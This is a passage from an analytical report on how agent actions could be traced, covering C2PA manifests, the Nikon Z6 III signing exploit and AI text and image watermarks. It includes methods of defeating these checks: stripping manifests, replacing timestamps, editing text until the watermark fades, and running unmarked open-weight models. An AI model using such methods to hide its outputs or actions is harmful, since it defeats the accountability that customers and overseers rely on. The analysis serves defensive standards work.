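One remedy is to send made-up values through a protocol's extension points. Chrome sends random reserved values in several TLS fields, so a server that can't handle unknown values fails at once, while its maker can still fix it. RFC 9170 warns that this is an imperfect substitute for real use, since a product might accept the reserved values and still reject a real extension.

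The 2026 revision of DMARC avoided the problem by leaving the version unchanged. According to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*, records still begin with the label "DMARC1", and the new features are optional tags.

So it isn't enough for an agent standard to reserve an optional field for the customer's instructions. If hardly anyone fills it in during the first few years, some checking tools may come to reject records that contain it. Anyone who later wanted to make the field compulsory would first have to replace those tools.

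### Did the power to refuse make the difference?

A plausible explanation for these outcomes is that repairs succeed when a few large parties can refuse anything that does not comply, but the cases only partly support it.

| Case | From the early choice to a compulsory repair | Who could refuse | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1982 to 2024 | Large mail providers | Refused unauthenticated bulk mail |
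| Caller ID | Late 1980s to 2021 | Phone companies | Mostly went on accepting unsigned calls |
| Web certificates | Mid-1990s to 2018 | Browser makers | Refused unlogged certificates |
| TLS version number | No compulsory repair | Browser makers | Worked around the faulty equipment |

Web certificates fit the explanation best, because a handful of browser makers were able to impose a rule on every issuer. Email fits too, since Google and Microsoft receive mail for 38.6% of the popular domains in Berezin's scan, in addition to the personal accounts they host. But senders did only as much as the providers demanded, which is why so many DMARC records specify no action.

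TLS is the counter-example. The same browser makers had the same power over websites, yet they accommodated faulty equipment because refusing to connect through it would have cut off their own users, who would have blamed the browser. In 2020 they refused connections that used TLS 1.0 and 1.1, when very few sites still needed them. Similarly, they stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days but took much longer with Symantec's. The number of gatekeepers was about the same each time, but refusing was much more disruptive in some cases than in others.

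Much of the delay with caller ID also arose because blocking all unsigned calls would have cut off many honest callers on older networks. Phone companies had less reason than mail providers to try, because they earn money from the calls, while a mail provider loses users if it lets spam through. The FCC did not propose a ban on accepting unsigned calls over internet-based connections until May 2026, when it also proposed stricter criteria for each rating.

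A large party with the power to refuse therefore seems to help when it loses little by refusing and the problem also harms it. With only four cases, it is hard to say how much each condition matters.

### What the analogy to AI agents cannot show

The repairs to email, caller ID and certificates all improved proof of identity, whether of a domain, a phone company or a website. None of them added a record of who authorised an act and within what limits, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone can add such a record later. The travel firm, the booking company and the hotel would all have to preserve the customer's condition about free cancellation as it passed between them, whereas an email receiver can check a DKIM signature without the help of every server that handled the message.

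Incentives may also differ. Gmail refuses unauthenticated mail partly because spam harms its own users. A hotel website that refused bookings from agents that didn't supply the customer's instructions would lose sales and gain little itself, so its position is closer to a phone company's than to Gmail's.

Some harms are also easier to notice than others. Spam and scam calls reach millions of people every day, and those people complain. People discover a missing record only when a dispute arises, so an accountability standard might work badly for years before anyone demanded a repair. These four cases are also famous because the harm was obvious, so they don't show what happens after early choices whose harm nobody noticed.

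Agents may be easier to repair in one respect, because operators can update their software in days, while some telephone equipment stays in service for decades. The forty years spent fixing email are therefore a poor forecast for agent standards. But many of the websites, payment systems and company databases that agents deal with change slowly, and much of the evidence would have to be kept there.

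## Which early choices shape what a C2PA record can say about an AI agent?

C2PA's record format is much younger than email or web certificates. The coalition published version 1.0 in December 2021 and version 2.4 in April 2026, so products have had only five years to come to depend on its early choices. C2PA has already reversed one major decision, which let the core standard name the people behind a file.

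### How a manifest works

C2PA is a Linux Foundation project of more than 300 organisations and individuals. Its technical unit, the manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a claim signature. Assertions are statements about a file, for example that a certain camera took the photo or that someone cropped it. The claim lists the assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature on the claim.

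Suppose the travel firm's image tool supports C2PA. When it saves the photo with the false garden, it does the following:

1. It writes the assertions. C2PA (2025) requires two in every manifest: a list of the actions performed on the file, and a "hard binding", which contains a hash of the file.
2. It computes a hash of each assertion and puts these hashes in the claim.
3. It signs the claim with its secret key and adds the certificate for the matching public key.
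4. It stores the manifest inside the photo file. The hard binding skips this part of the file, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.

A checking tool, or validator, repeats the calculations. If someone later repaints the garden in the photo, the photo no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. The forger could replace that hash with a correct one, but then the assertion would not match the claim. Correcting the claim as well would invalidate the signature, and the forger cannot make a new signature without the secret key. The validator also checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its trust list.

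When another tool edits the photo, it adds a new manifest and keeps the old ones. If the hotel took the original with a C2PA camera, the firm's tool would list that photo as an ingredient, meaning an earlier file that went into the new one, and record whether the original's manifest passed the checks. A manifest can include a thumbnail of each ingredient, so the customer might be able to see the car park.

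The chain can have gaps, because someone may edit the file with software that doesn't support C2PA. The next compliant tool can still add a manifest, and C2PA holds that people can then trust the file based on its latest signer.

### The choices behind the format

C2PA's designers preferred existing technology, so they adopted X.509 certificates, which browsers use to check websites and which have been used for PDF signatures since 2000. Version 2.0 of the standard allows tools to sign only with these certificates. C2PA defends the choice by citing more than 30 years of use.

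X.509 certificates expire. A website replaces its certificate regularly, but a published photo keeps its old signature. C2PA signers can therefore add a timestamp from an independent authority, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. Files can still fail the checks later. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates, and notes that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

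A manifest stored inside the file can reach people the creator never expected without anyone running a central database, but it is also easy to lose. C2PA does not prevent anyone from removing the whole manifest, and many social media platforms drop it when they resize a picture. A company can keep a copy elsewhere and add a watermark to the file that links to it.

C2PA is voluntary, and it encourages toolmakers to let creators choose whether to include certain information. A missing manifest therefore doesn't prove anything, because a firm may have removed it to hide something or its tool may never have made one.

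The choice to have a product sign the manifest matters most for accountability. The certificate on the travel firm's photo would normally lead to the maker of the image tool. It would not name the firm that used the tool or the employee who set up the agent.

### How names left the core standard

In early versions of the standard, trust rested on the "actor" behind the signing key, and a manifest could include credentials that identified individual actors. Version 2.0, published in January 2024 and described in its version history as a significant departure, removed the field for actors from the list of actions, the names of people from the data attached to assertions, and the section on W3C Verifiable Credentials, a format for signed digital statements about a person or organisation. It also introduced an official trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software.

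C2PA's core standard does not attribute content to people or organisations, mainly for privacy reasons. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the aim is to protect privacy as far as possible, so attribution is left to extensions for communities that understand the risks of revealing who made something. A photographer documenting police violence, for example, may have good reason to prove that a picture came from a camera without proving whose camera it was.

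Version 2.0 also separated "created" assertions, which the signing product itself makes, from "gathered" ones, which it only passes on. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the signer does not vouch for gathered assertions. If the travel firm typed its name into the image tool, the tool could pass the name on as a gathered assertion without confirming it.

A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), took over the question of who was behind a file. It had a draft identity assertion by April 2024, three months after C2PA's change, and later moved to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), with an Adobe employee as chair. Perry and Scouten (2025) write in *C2PA & CAWG* that C2PA covers "what and how" and CAWG covers "who".

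The privacy argument is strong for photographers and weaker for AI agents. A commercial agent's operator is usually a company, which has little need for anonymity when, for example, it advertises hotel rooms. But the core standard treats a company's agent and a photographer's camera the same way.

### The trust list and the conformance programme

C2PA first used an interim trust list to determine whose signatures its checking website, Verify, would show as valid. It froze this list on 1 January 2026 and is replacing it with the official one. Certificates from the old list will eventually expire, and products will then need new ones. However, C2PA promises that anything signed while an old certificate was valid will always count as valid under the old rules.

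Verify will label old signatures to distinguish them from new ones, but other validators don't have to accept the interim list. A photo from 2024 could therefore pass in one tool and fail in another, even though both follow the rules.

The official list comes with a conformance programme. A company that makes a signing product must enter a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that the product meets the specification and security requirements. C2PA then puts the product on a public list, and the company can get a certificate from an approved issuer. The issuer may also require live evidence from the device, such as a statement from its security hardware that nobody has tampered with it. The certificate records the product's assurance level, which depends on how much scrutiny the product passed.

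Golaszewski and colleagues examined an early version of the programme and found that it certified products based largely on what companies reported about themselves. Nobody inspected how the products worked or read their source code. The programme also had no security requirements for validators, so a tool could be on the public list and still skip important checks. C2PA says the programme allows for third-party testing, which is weaker than requiring it.

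The customer in the travel case would learn little even from a high assurance level. It would show that the image tool probably protects its secret key well, but such a tool can still replace a car park with a garden in an image.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in an update on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the method. He put a memory card holding another camera's picture into the Z6 III, then used a mode that combines an existing picture with a new one. He left the lens cap on, so the new picture was black and added nothing. The camera signed the result, and it passed the official online check. Later he did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying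 an aeroplane.

Horshack did not need to break any cryptography or steal the key, because the camera signed a false record for him.

Nikon suspended the service and told users it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. This also removed the proof attached to honest photos. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why even this step achieved little. Cameras that already held a certificate could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Validators did not check by default whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, although Horshack's pictures failed when he forced the check.

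Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's validator still reported one of the AI images as validly signed, while another validator reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation. Nikon's authenticity service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days. Nikon also acted quickly, but validator developers had not turned on the necessary check by default.

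C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional partly for privacy, because a validator that asks an issuer about a certificate may reveal who is looking at which content. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could instead download a complete list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the specification forbids this method.

C2PA recommends that the signing tool attach proof, when it signs, that its certificate has not been revoked. Such proof would not have exposed Horshack's first fakes, because Nikon had not yet revoked any certificates when the camera signed them.

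### The travel firm's manifest

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from July, shows how to label AI-made content. Following its examples, a full manifest for the false garden might contain this:

| Part of the manifest | Possible content | Does the tool have to include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent ingredient | The hotel's original photo | Yes |
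| `softwareAgent` | "Example Image Editor", version 3.1 | Yes |
| `digitalSourceType` | A code for a photo altered with generative AI | Yes |
| `changes` | The rectangle where the garden replaced the car park | No, but recommended if the tool can record it |
| `c2pa.ai-disclosure` | The model's type, name and web address, and the level of human oversight | No |
| `inputTo` ingredient | The prompt "Replace the car park with a garden" | No |
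| Hard binding | A hash of the edited photo | Yes |

If the tool includes the disclosure, only the model's type is required. The white paper is guidance, and the specification takes precedence where they differ.

Toolmakers may also interpret the codes differently. One code means that AI created the whole picture without relying on existing media, and another means that AI altered an existing picture. The white paper uses both in its examples of edited files. If the travel firm's tool applied the wrong one, the customer might conclude that the hotel did not exist.

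### What the manifest would tell the customer

The manifest partly identifies the software that acted. It lists the image tool and, if the tool's maker discloses it, the model. But the travel firm's agent might well send the photo to a separate image service, which would then sign the manifest and enter its own name. The manifest need not mention the agent that gave the order, and it would not include the agent's system prompt unless someone added the prompt as an input.

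None of the fields in the white paper identifies the running copy of the agent. A developer could add a custom field for a session number, but another company's validator could not interpret the number.

The record also doesn't identify the operator unless the same company makes and runs the tool. An AI company that signs pictures from its own image generator can be traced through its certificate. A small travel firm is more likely to use another company's tool, so the certificate would lead to the software company instead. A customer might be able to get the travel firm's name if the software company keeps records of its users and agrees to share them.

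The record of who authorised the edit depends on optional fields. Including the prompt would help, but the white paper warns that prompts can contain personal data and tells toolmakers to obtain consent first. In the travel case, the agent would probably have written the prompt for the image service, so the manifest could contain the exact instruction without showing whether a manager had asked for the edit.

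The human oversight field has the same weakness. One of its values, "prompt_guided", suggests that a person directed the work, but an image service may be unable to tell whether a prompt came from a person or an agent.

The manifest is most informative about what happened to the photo and in what order. It lists the edits with their times and links the finished photo to the original. C2PA also recommends that tools state whether the list of actions is complete.

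The recorded times may be wrong, though. The signing tool supplies the time of each edit. Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone can replace the independent timestamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement would make the signature look newer. The travel firm could then suggest that it edited the photo after the customer booked. A customer with a saved copy of the earlier file could disprove this, but few people save hotel listings.

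### What the identity assertion adds

CAWG's *Identity Assertion* lets a party prove that it controls a digital identity and attach that identity to a file made by it or on its behalf. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials and publishes open-source tools for them, describes two ways to do this in its guide to identity assertions. An organisation can sign with its own X.509 certificate, and an individual can use an aggregator, a third party that collects and verifies evidence of who they are.

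The travel firm could therefore identify itself as the operator by adding its name to the photo as an organisation. This would be strong evidence that the firm vouched for the file, but it would not show whether anyone there had approved the garden.

It is less clear whether the assertion could name the agent itself. C2PA's glossary counts software as an actor, so the wording doesn't obviously exclude an agent with its own credential, but the two existing methods are for organisations and individuals. A public discussion with the group's co-chair included "agentic identity" among its topics, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap*, but a discussion topic is far from a working method.

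The assertion also needs its own system of trust. Anyone can create an issuer that vouches for any identity, so the Content Authenticity Initiative's software trusts only aggregators on an explicit list, according to *Using the CAWG identity assertion*. Two validators with different lists could disagree about whether the travel firm's photo had a known author.

According to DIF, future versions will probably accept more kinds of credential, including W3C Verifiable Credentials, which C2PA's core standard stopped supporting in 2024.

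The bigger problem is that firms with something to hide have the least reason to sign. A travel firm that deliberately posts false photos can leave out the identity assertion, and the manifest will still be valid. A booking website could refuse listings without that assertion, but C2PA doesn't require it to.

### Why a purchase leaves no manifest

C2PA defines an asset as a file or stream of data, and an action as something that an actor does to an asset. These definitions cover the photo. But when the booking company's agent pays for a non-refundable room, it changes entries in other companies' databases, and there is no file it could attach a manifest to. The hotel could put a manifest in a PDF receipt, but that manifest would describe how the PDF was made and would not prove that the customer had agreed to the terms.

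C2PA comes closer to covering written messages, because tools have been able to embed a manifest in plain text since version 2.3, dated December 2025. If the travel firm's agent had sent the customer a written description of the garden, the text could in principle have carried a record of the software that wrote it.

This still would not help with the handover between the two agents, where the customer's condition about free cancellation disappeared. The handover was a request between two programs, and neither company would normally publish it as a document. Even if both companies signed it, the manifest would show only that the text had not changed since signing. The standard has no field for the limits a principal sets, so the manifest would not show whether the text matched what the customer had asked for.

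### Criticisms and C2PA's replies

Moving identity to an extension did not settle privacy concerns. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* discusses this move and examines C2PA data as a new source of information that companies can store and use. Edit histories, locations and prompts can reveal something about a person even when no name is attached.

C2PA tries to limit this by letting toolmakers leave some parts of a file out of the hash, so that someone can remove the location later without breaking the signature. But this also weakens the evidence. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without any warning. They propose extra signatures that would allow someone to remove private data but not alter it, which seems a better compromise.

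Critics also object that a manifest can be false and still have a valid signature. C2PA's *FAQs* say that faking a Content Credential would require breaking modern cryptography, which is infeasible. The Nikon case shows that this is wrong in practice. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) considers another attack, replacing one manifest with another. Its tables show that a surviving watermark or a stored copy of the record can sometimes reveal the swap.

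C2PA's better reply is that the standard was never meant to judge whether a record is true. A valid manifest shows that the record has not changed and that a particular key signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes the system in nearly the same terms, so the disagreement is largely about how companies present Content Credentials to the public. Golaszewski and colleagues say that promotional material has sometimes overstated what the credentials prove, and they advise against relying on them yet as legal evidence. A court in the travel case could reasonably treat the manifest as a signed statement by the toolmaker's software and compare it with the logs.

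The trust list affects who can take part. A developer needs a certificate from an approved issuer, and getting one requires an evaluation and a legal agreement. Each issuer sets its own fees. These requirements and fees could seriously burden a small company or a volunteer project that builds agents.

C2PA replies that the standard is free to use, that developers need not join the coalition, and that any issuer that meets the published policy can apply to the list. The specification also allows validators to use other trust lists. These are real safeguards, and some control over issuers is necessary because without it anyone could sign as a trustworthy camera. But most people will see whatever a popular validator shows by default, so being on an alternative list may help an issuer little.

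### How firmly these choices are locked in

The test for lock-in gives different results for different parts of the standard. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Choice | Current state | What a change would need |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificates | Fixed | New signing software in every product, and new validators |
| Signature by the product | Fixed since 2024, after a reversal | A new trust model and trust list |
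| Names of people and organisations | Removed from the core, available as an extension | Validators that support the extension and agree on issuers |
| Interim trust list | Frozen, with old signatures still recognised by some tools | Nothing further, since the official list replaces it |
| Optional revocation checks | Open | A change of default in validators |
| Running copy and the principal's instructions | Open, with no dedicated field | An agreed format, and a reason for companies to use it |

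Much already depends on the fixed choices: the products on the conformance list, their certificates, the validators that read them and every file the products have signed. New software can replace the products and validators over time, but it cannot add an operator's name to photos already in circulation.

C2PA can change the specification. Its technical working group is open to all members and decides by consensus, under a steering committee of 11. C2PA can move fast, as it did when it removed human identity in a single release, and version 2.3 adopted some of the fixes that Golaszewski and colleagues had suggested. But version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns, and the working group had already edited version 2.1 to prepare it for standardisation by ISO, the international standards body, whose added procedures could slow later changes.

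Adding an optional field to C2PA is much easier than adding a compulsory one. The specification allows new optional fields without a new version number, and validators are supposed to cope with data they don't recognise. C2PA could therefore add an optional field for a running copy with little disruption, and old validators should not break as some old web equipment did when TLS changed. They would probably ignore the field, so a customer with an old validator would see a valid manifest and no sign that the information existed. A compulsory field would require every toolmaker to update its product. The developers of image tools would bear the expense, while the benefits would go mainly to people like the customer.

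The identity assertion acts as a gateway by adding names to a standard that no longer covers them. It works only if a file's operator chooses to use it and the validator supports it.

C2PA could have removed individuals' names from the core standard but kept optional names for organisations. That would have protected photographers and still given commercial operators a standard place to identify themselves. Early versions supported named actors, so this was probably workable. But CAWG drafted the extension within months, and it can carry the same information, so the choice may have done little harm. The harm would be greater if most validators never supported the extension.

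C2PA has no field for the running copy of an agent or for its principal's instructions. This omission is harder to call a mistake, because C2PA set out to describe files, and in 2021 few people expected software agents to edit listings and book rooms on their own. C2PA can still add both fields for future files.

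## What does a watermark record, and who controls the detector?

A watermark can remain in a photo after a platform removes the C2PA manifest, but it holds much less information than the manifest, and the company that developed the watermark usually decides who can use the detector.

### Marking text with a list of favoured words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence the pick.

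A simple method from 2023 shows the principle, although the largest AI companies now use others. The software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary in half, then makes the tokens in one half, the "green list", slightly more likely. The split changes with the previous token, so no word is always favoured. A detector with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens.

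Suppose a hotel listing has 200 tokens and 125 of them are green. Without a watermark, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. The listing is 25 tokens over, which is 3.5 standard deviations (z = 3.5). About 2 in 10,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, replaces the list with a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It pairs the candidates and computes a score of 0 or 1 for each from the secret key, the candidate and the few tokens before it. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners and gives them new scores, repeating this until one token is left.

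The green list makes some words more common. The tournament avoids this on average, because every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities and the key is equally likely to favour either candidate in a pair.

The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text. In unmarked text they should average 0.5. When two different tokens meet in the tournament, at least one scores 1 three times out of four, so the winner averages 0.75. When they are the same token, the winner averages 0.5. The mark therefore exists only where the model had a real choice. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code carries little of the mark for the same reason.

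Short texts are also hard to check for a watermark. OpenAI tested its own method, textGrain, on passages about psychology, and the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

### Marking images

Google adds its image watermark to the finished picture, so the method works with any image generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder network that changes the pixels slightly and a decoder network that detects the change. The training process trains the decoder to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones and limits how visibly the encoder alters a picture. It also applies common edits, such as cropping and compression, so that the decoder learns to read damaged marks.

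The developers tested whether the mark was invisible by looking at marked and original pictures side by side and trying to pick out the marked one. They wanted the mark to be so hard to see that they would do little better than guessing.

### How much a watermark can say

A detector that reports only whether it found a mark gives one bit of information, a yes or a no. Identifying one of a million operators takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no answers have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Images have room for this. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners can hide a 136-bit message, called the payload, in a 512 by 512 pixel image.

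Longer messages are more fragile, though. Suppose that after someone has compressed a picture, the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, and that errors are independent. It would read a 20-bit message without error 82% of the time, but a 136-bit message only 25% of the time. A designer could instead use the 136 bits to repeat the 20-bit message five times and take the majority value for each bit, which would make an error very unlikely. In practice errors may cluster, for example when someone crops the picture. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off in which a longer payload reduces either robustness or picture quality.

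Text has less room to record which operator produced it. Each operator could have a separate key, but the detector would have to try a million keys. With a false-alarm rate of 2 in 10,000, a 200-token listing would match about 200 operators by chance. To keep the risk of any false match to 1%, each test would need a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100 million, which requires a z-score of about 5.6. With the same share of green tokens, a listing would need about 500 tokens to reach that score.

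### The five questions

Suppose the travel firm's agent used OpenAI's image tool to replace the car park with a garden. OpenAI's public checker could show the customer that OpenAI's tools had processed the photo, which partly answers the question of which software acted. But according to OpenAI, the checker reports only whether it finds a supported signal, so the customer would not learn which agent ordered the edit or what its system prompt contained.

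Anthropic says that nobody can trace its text watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat, so the mark doesn't identify the operator either. This protects users who have done nothing wrong, and it is at least as much a choice as a technical limit. Google's payloads can distinguish between the companies that use its watermarking service, and Meta (2025) uses invisible marks to verify who posted a video first and which tools made it.

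The marks in use also leave out the running copy, the principal's instructions and the order of events, and they can't show how much the AI changed. Apple (2026) announced in June that photos edited with its AI tools would automatically carry SynthID. Those tools can straighten a horizon or remove a distraction, so a photo with a straightened horizon would get the same kind of mark as a photo with a false garden. Similarly, Claude's text watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

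### Marking what an agent does

The purchase is harder to mark than the photo. *AgentMark* (2026) points out that an agent's text may turn into a simple action, such as bookmarking a post, and the words that carried the mark disappear. The booking agent's final request would contain little more than a hotel, some dates and a rate, leaving no choice of wording that could carry a mark.

Researchers have therefore tried to mark the agent's decisions. If an agent could equally well check prices or reviews next, a secret key can determine which it does, and over many steps these choices form a detectable pattern. AgentMark hides an identifier in this way without changing the probability of each action.

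*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the watermark closest to what the customer needs. The mark carries an identifier for the agent's owner and ties it to a public 128-bit number for one session. In the travel case, the mark could identify both the booking company and the running copy of its agent.

But the scheme has drawbacks as evidence. The owner has to log the probability of every available action at each step, so the booking company would keep the records that might prove its own fault. Anyone with the secret key can also fabricate evidence against any owner, and the scheme relies on key holders being honest.

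Capacity also limits what a watermark can record. A choice between two equally likely actions carries at most one bit, so a booking with ten such choices could carry at most 10 bits, about half the number needed to identify one of a million operators.

Marks on actions can also be fragile. Earlier schemes depend on the exact name of each action, so renaming a tool can hide the mark. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) groups actions by meaning instead, which raised detection after rewriting from 5–17% to 49–66% across five models. The paper says earlier work on agent watermarks had studied removal but not forgery, and it describes the purpose as helping owners prove that an agent is theirs and deter copying. A digital signature on the booking request would identify the operator more simply, if the operator were willing to sign.

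### False alarms

The figure of 2 in 10,000 in the green-list example assumes that ordinary writing lands on the list half the time. That holds on average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key for everything. If its green lists happen to contain many common word pairs, the detector will wrongly flag human writing more often. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-alarm rate is then 1%, but a company with one of the bad keys has a rate of 10%.

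Researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several methods, with detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. For the green-list method, up to 15% of keys had a false-alarm rate above 1.5%, depending on the type of text. TextGrain averaged about 1%, although some keys had more than double that rate.

SynthID's detector did worst. It has no formula for its false-alarm rate, so users must set its threshold using a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages, and it worked well on similar pages, but on Python code every key failed, and the average key flagged more than a third of unmarked samples. The researchers had no access to the detectors that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run, so those detectors' false-alarm rates may differ.

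A much stricter threshold solved the problem for most methods. It made detectors miss only slightly more watermarked texts of 1,000 tokens, but the loss was greater for short texts. This remedy requires a formula that holds for any kind of text, which SynthID's detector lacks. Dao and colleagues recommend against using detectors of this type where a false accusation would do serious harm. That seems right for a court, at least until the companies publish false-alarm rates for the kind of text in dispute.

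### Removal and forgery

Editing quickly weakens a text watermark. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

Image marks survive everyday changes better, but not determined attacks. *MarkNull* (2026) tested several attacks on 20 pictures with Google's mark. The mark resisted one attack but failed against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but Gowal and colleagues also say that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

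An attacker might instead add a mark to a genuine photo, for example to convince customers that a hotel's real garden is fake. Google defends against this by making each mark depend on the picture, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another. Gowal and colleagues also suggest storing a fingerprint of every generated picture and accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But a forger may be able to get a valid mark without attacking the watermark, by using an AI tool to make a trivial edit to the genuine photo.

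A detected mark is fairly good evidence that a company's tools processed a picture at some point, but a missing mark proves almost nothing. OpenAI's checker reports no firm conclusion when it finds no signal.

### Models that anyone can download

SynthID-Text and textGrain add their watermarks in the software that picks the tokens. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run that software themselves, so they can leave the watermark out. A travel firm that wanted to avoid detection could use such a model.

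Researchers have tried putting the mark into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that an operator can't simply switch it off. Dao and colleagues tested one such method for text, GaussMark, which detected 99.4% of marked passages at the usual threshold and 89.4% at the stricter one. But every downloaded copy has the same weights and therefore the same mark, so even a perfect mark would identify only the model, not which of its thousands of operators had used it.

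### Who may run the detector

The text watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI use require the same secret key for marking and detection. Anyone with the key can check a text, but can also write one that passes as the company's. A digital signature avoids this problem because its public key can check a signature but not create one. Cryptographers have built an experimental text watermark that works similarly, so anyone can check it without being able to forge it.

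An attacker who can freely run an image watermark detector can keep editing a picture until the mark disappears. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the detector on its own servers and limiting how many pictures each person may check.

These are reasons for caution, but the companies have reached different conclusions about access. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Detector | What it can find | Who may use it |
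|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Marks in images, video and audio from Google and its partners | Anyone |
| OpenAI's public checker | OpenAI's marks and C2PA records in images, audio and PDFs | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | OpenAI's text watermark | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic's text detector | Claude's text watermark | Bodies such as regulators, police, media and researchers, and some businesses checking their own Claude text |

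Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that the company tested its detector with journalists and media professionals before opening it to everyone. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the restrictions on its detector and says that the company plans to expand access. OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed marks and false alarms.

Suppose the travel firm's agent had promised free cancellation in an email, and the firm claimed that a junior employee had written it without permission. The customer couldn't test the email for a text watermark, and would have to persuade a regulator or journalist with access to the detector to test it. The problem is worse if the customer blames the developer of the AI model, because the developer would control the key, the threshold and access to a test that might produce evidence against it.

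### When rivals adopt one company's scheme

Google's image watermark, SynthID, has spread to its competitors. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that images from ChatGPT, Codex and the OpenAI API would carry it, and in July the company extended it to audio. Apple's June announcement covered pictures from its Image Playground app and edited photos. Google's page lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as partners whose files its detector can recognise, and says Apple will join them soon. InfoQ (2026) also lists the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter.

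Sharing the scheme lets customers check a photo in one place without knowing which company's tool made it. It also resembles Arthur's model of lock-in, because each company that joins makes Google's detector more useful.

The disadvantage is that several competitors now depend on one company's technology. An attack that works on one partner's pictures may work on the others'. Partners can also compare pictures before and after marking, and Gowal and colleagues note that such pairs make attacks easier.

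Claude's text watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, but Anthropic has its own key, so a detector with Google's key can't recognise Claude's text. OpenAI chose a different method. Someone checking whether any of the three companies' models wrote a hotel listing would need access to three detectors.

Meta's open-source alternative, Meta Seal, covers images, video, audio and text. A company can adopt it and run the detector itself without depending on Google. However, open software also gives attackers more to study, and Gowal and colleagues warn that marks become particularly easy to remove when the models are public.

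A watermarking scheme is less locked in than a keyboard layout. SynthID adds its image mark after generation, so a company could use a different mark for new pictures without changing its image generator, and a platform could run both detectors. The main obstacle to switching is the marked pictures already online. Gowal and colleagues explain that developers can keep improving a decoder, but it must still recognise marks from older encoders. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and anyone checking them depends on Google to keep a detector working.

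Access to the detector is much easier to change. Google opened its detector without altering any pictures, and Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for text. The shared secret key is harder to change, because a company that wanted outsiders to check text independently would need a new kind of watermark.

### Finding a lost manifest

A watermark can also lead back to a C2PA record. C2PA calls such a link a soft binding, and has included it since version 1.0. For the travel firm's photo, it could work like this:

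1. The image tool hides a reference number in the edited photo as a watermark.
2. The tool creates a manifest that includes the number, and stores a copy in an online database.
3. A booking website resizes the photo and drops the attached manifest.
4. The customer's validator reads the number from the photo and fetches the manifest from the database.
5. The validator checks the manifest's signature. The hash in the hard binding no longer matches the resized photo, so the customer compares the photo with the thumbnail in the manifest.

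Capacity is not a serious obstacle. A 34-bit reference number is enough to distinguish ten billion pictures, so a 136-bit payload could hold three copies of the number to protect against errors.

This makes the watermark a partial gateway between the two systems. A short mark can stand for a full record, including the operator's name if the travel firm added an identity assertion. But this works only if someone maintains the database, the customer's validator can read the mark, and nobody has copied the mark onto a different photo. The recovered manifest also has the same gaps as the original.

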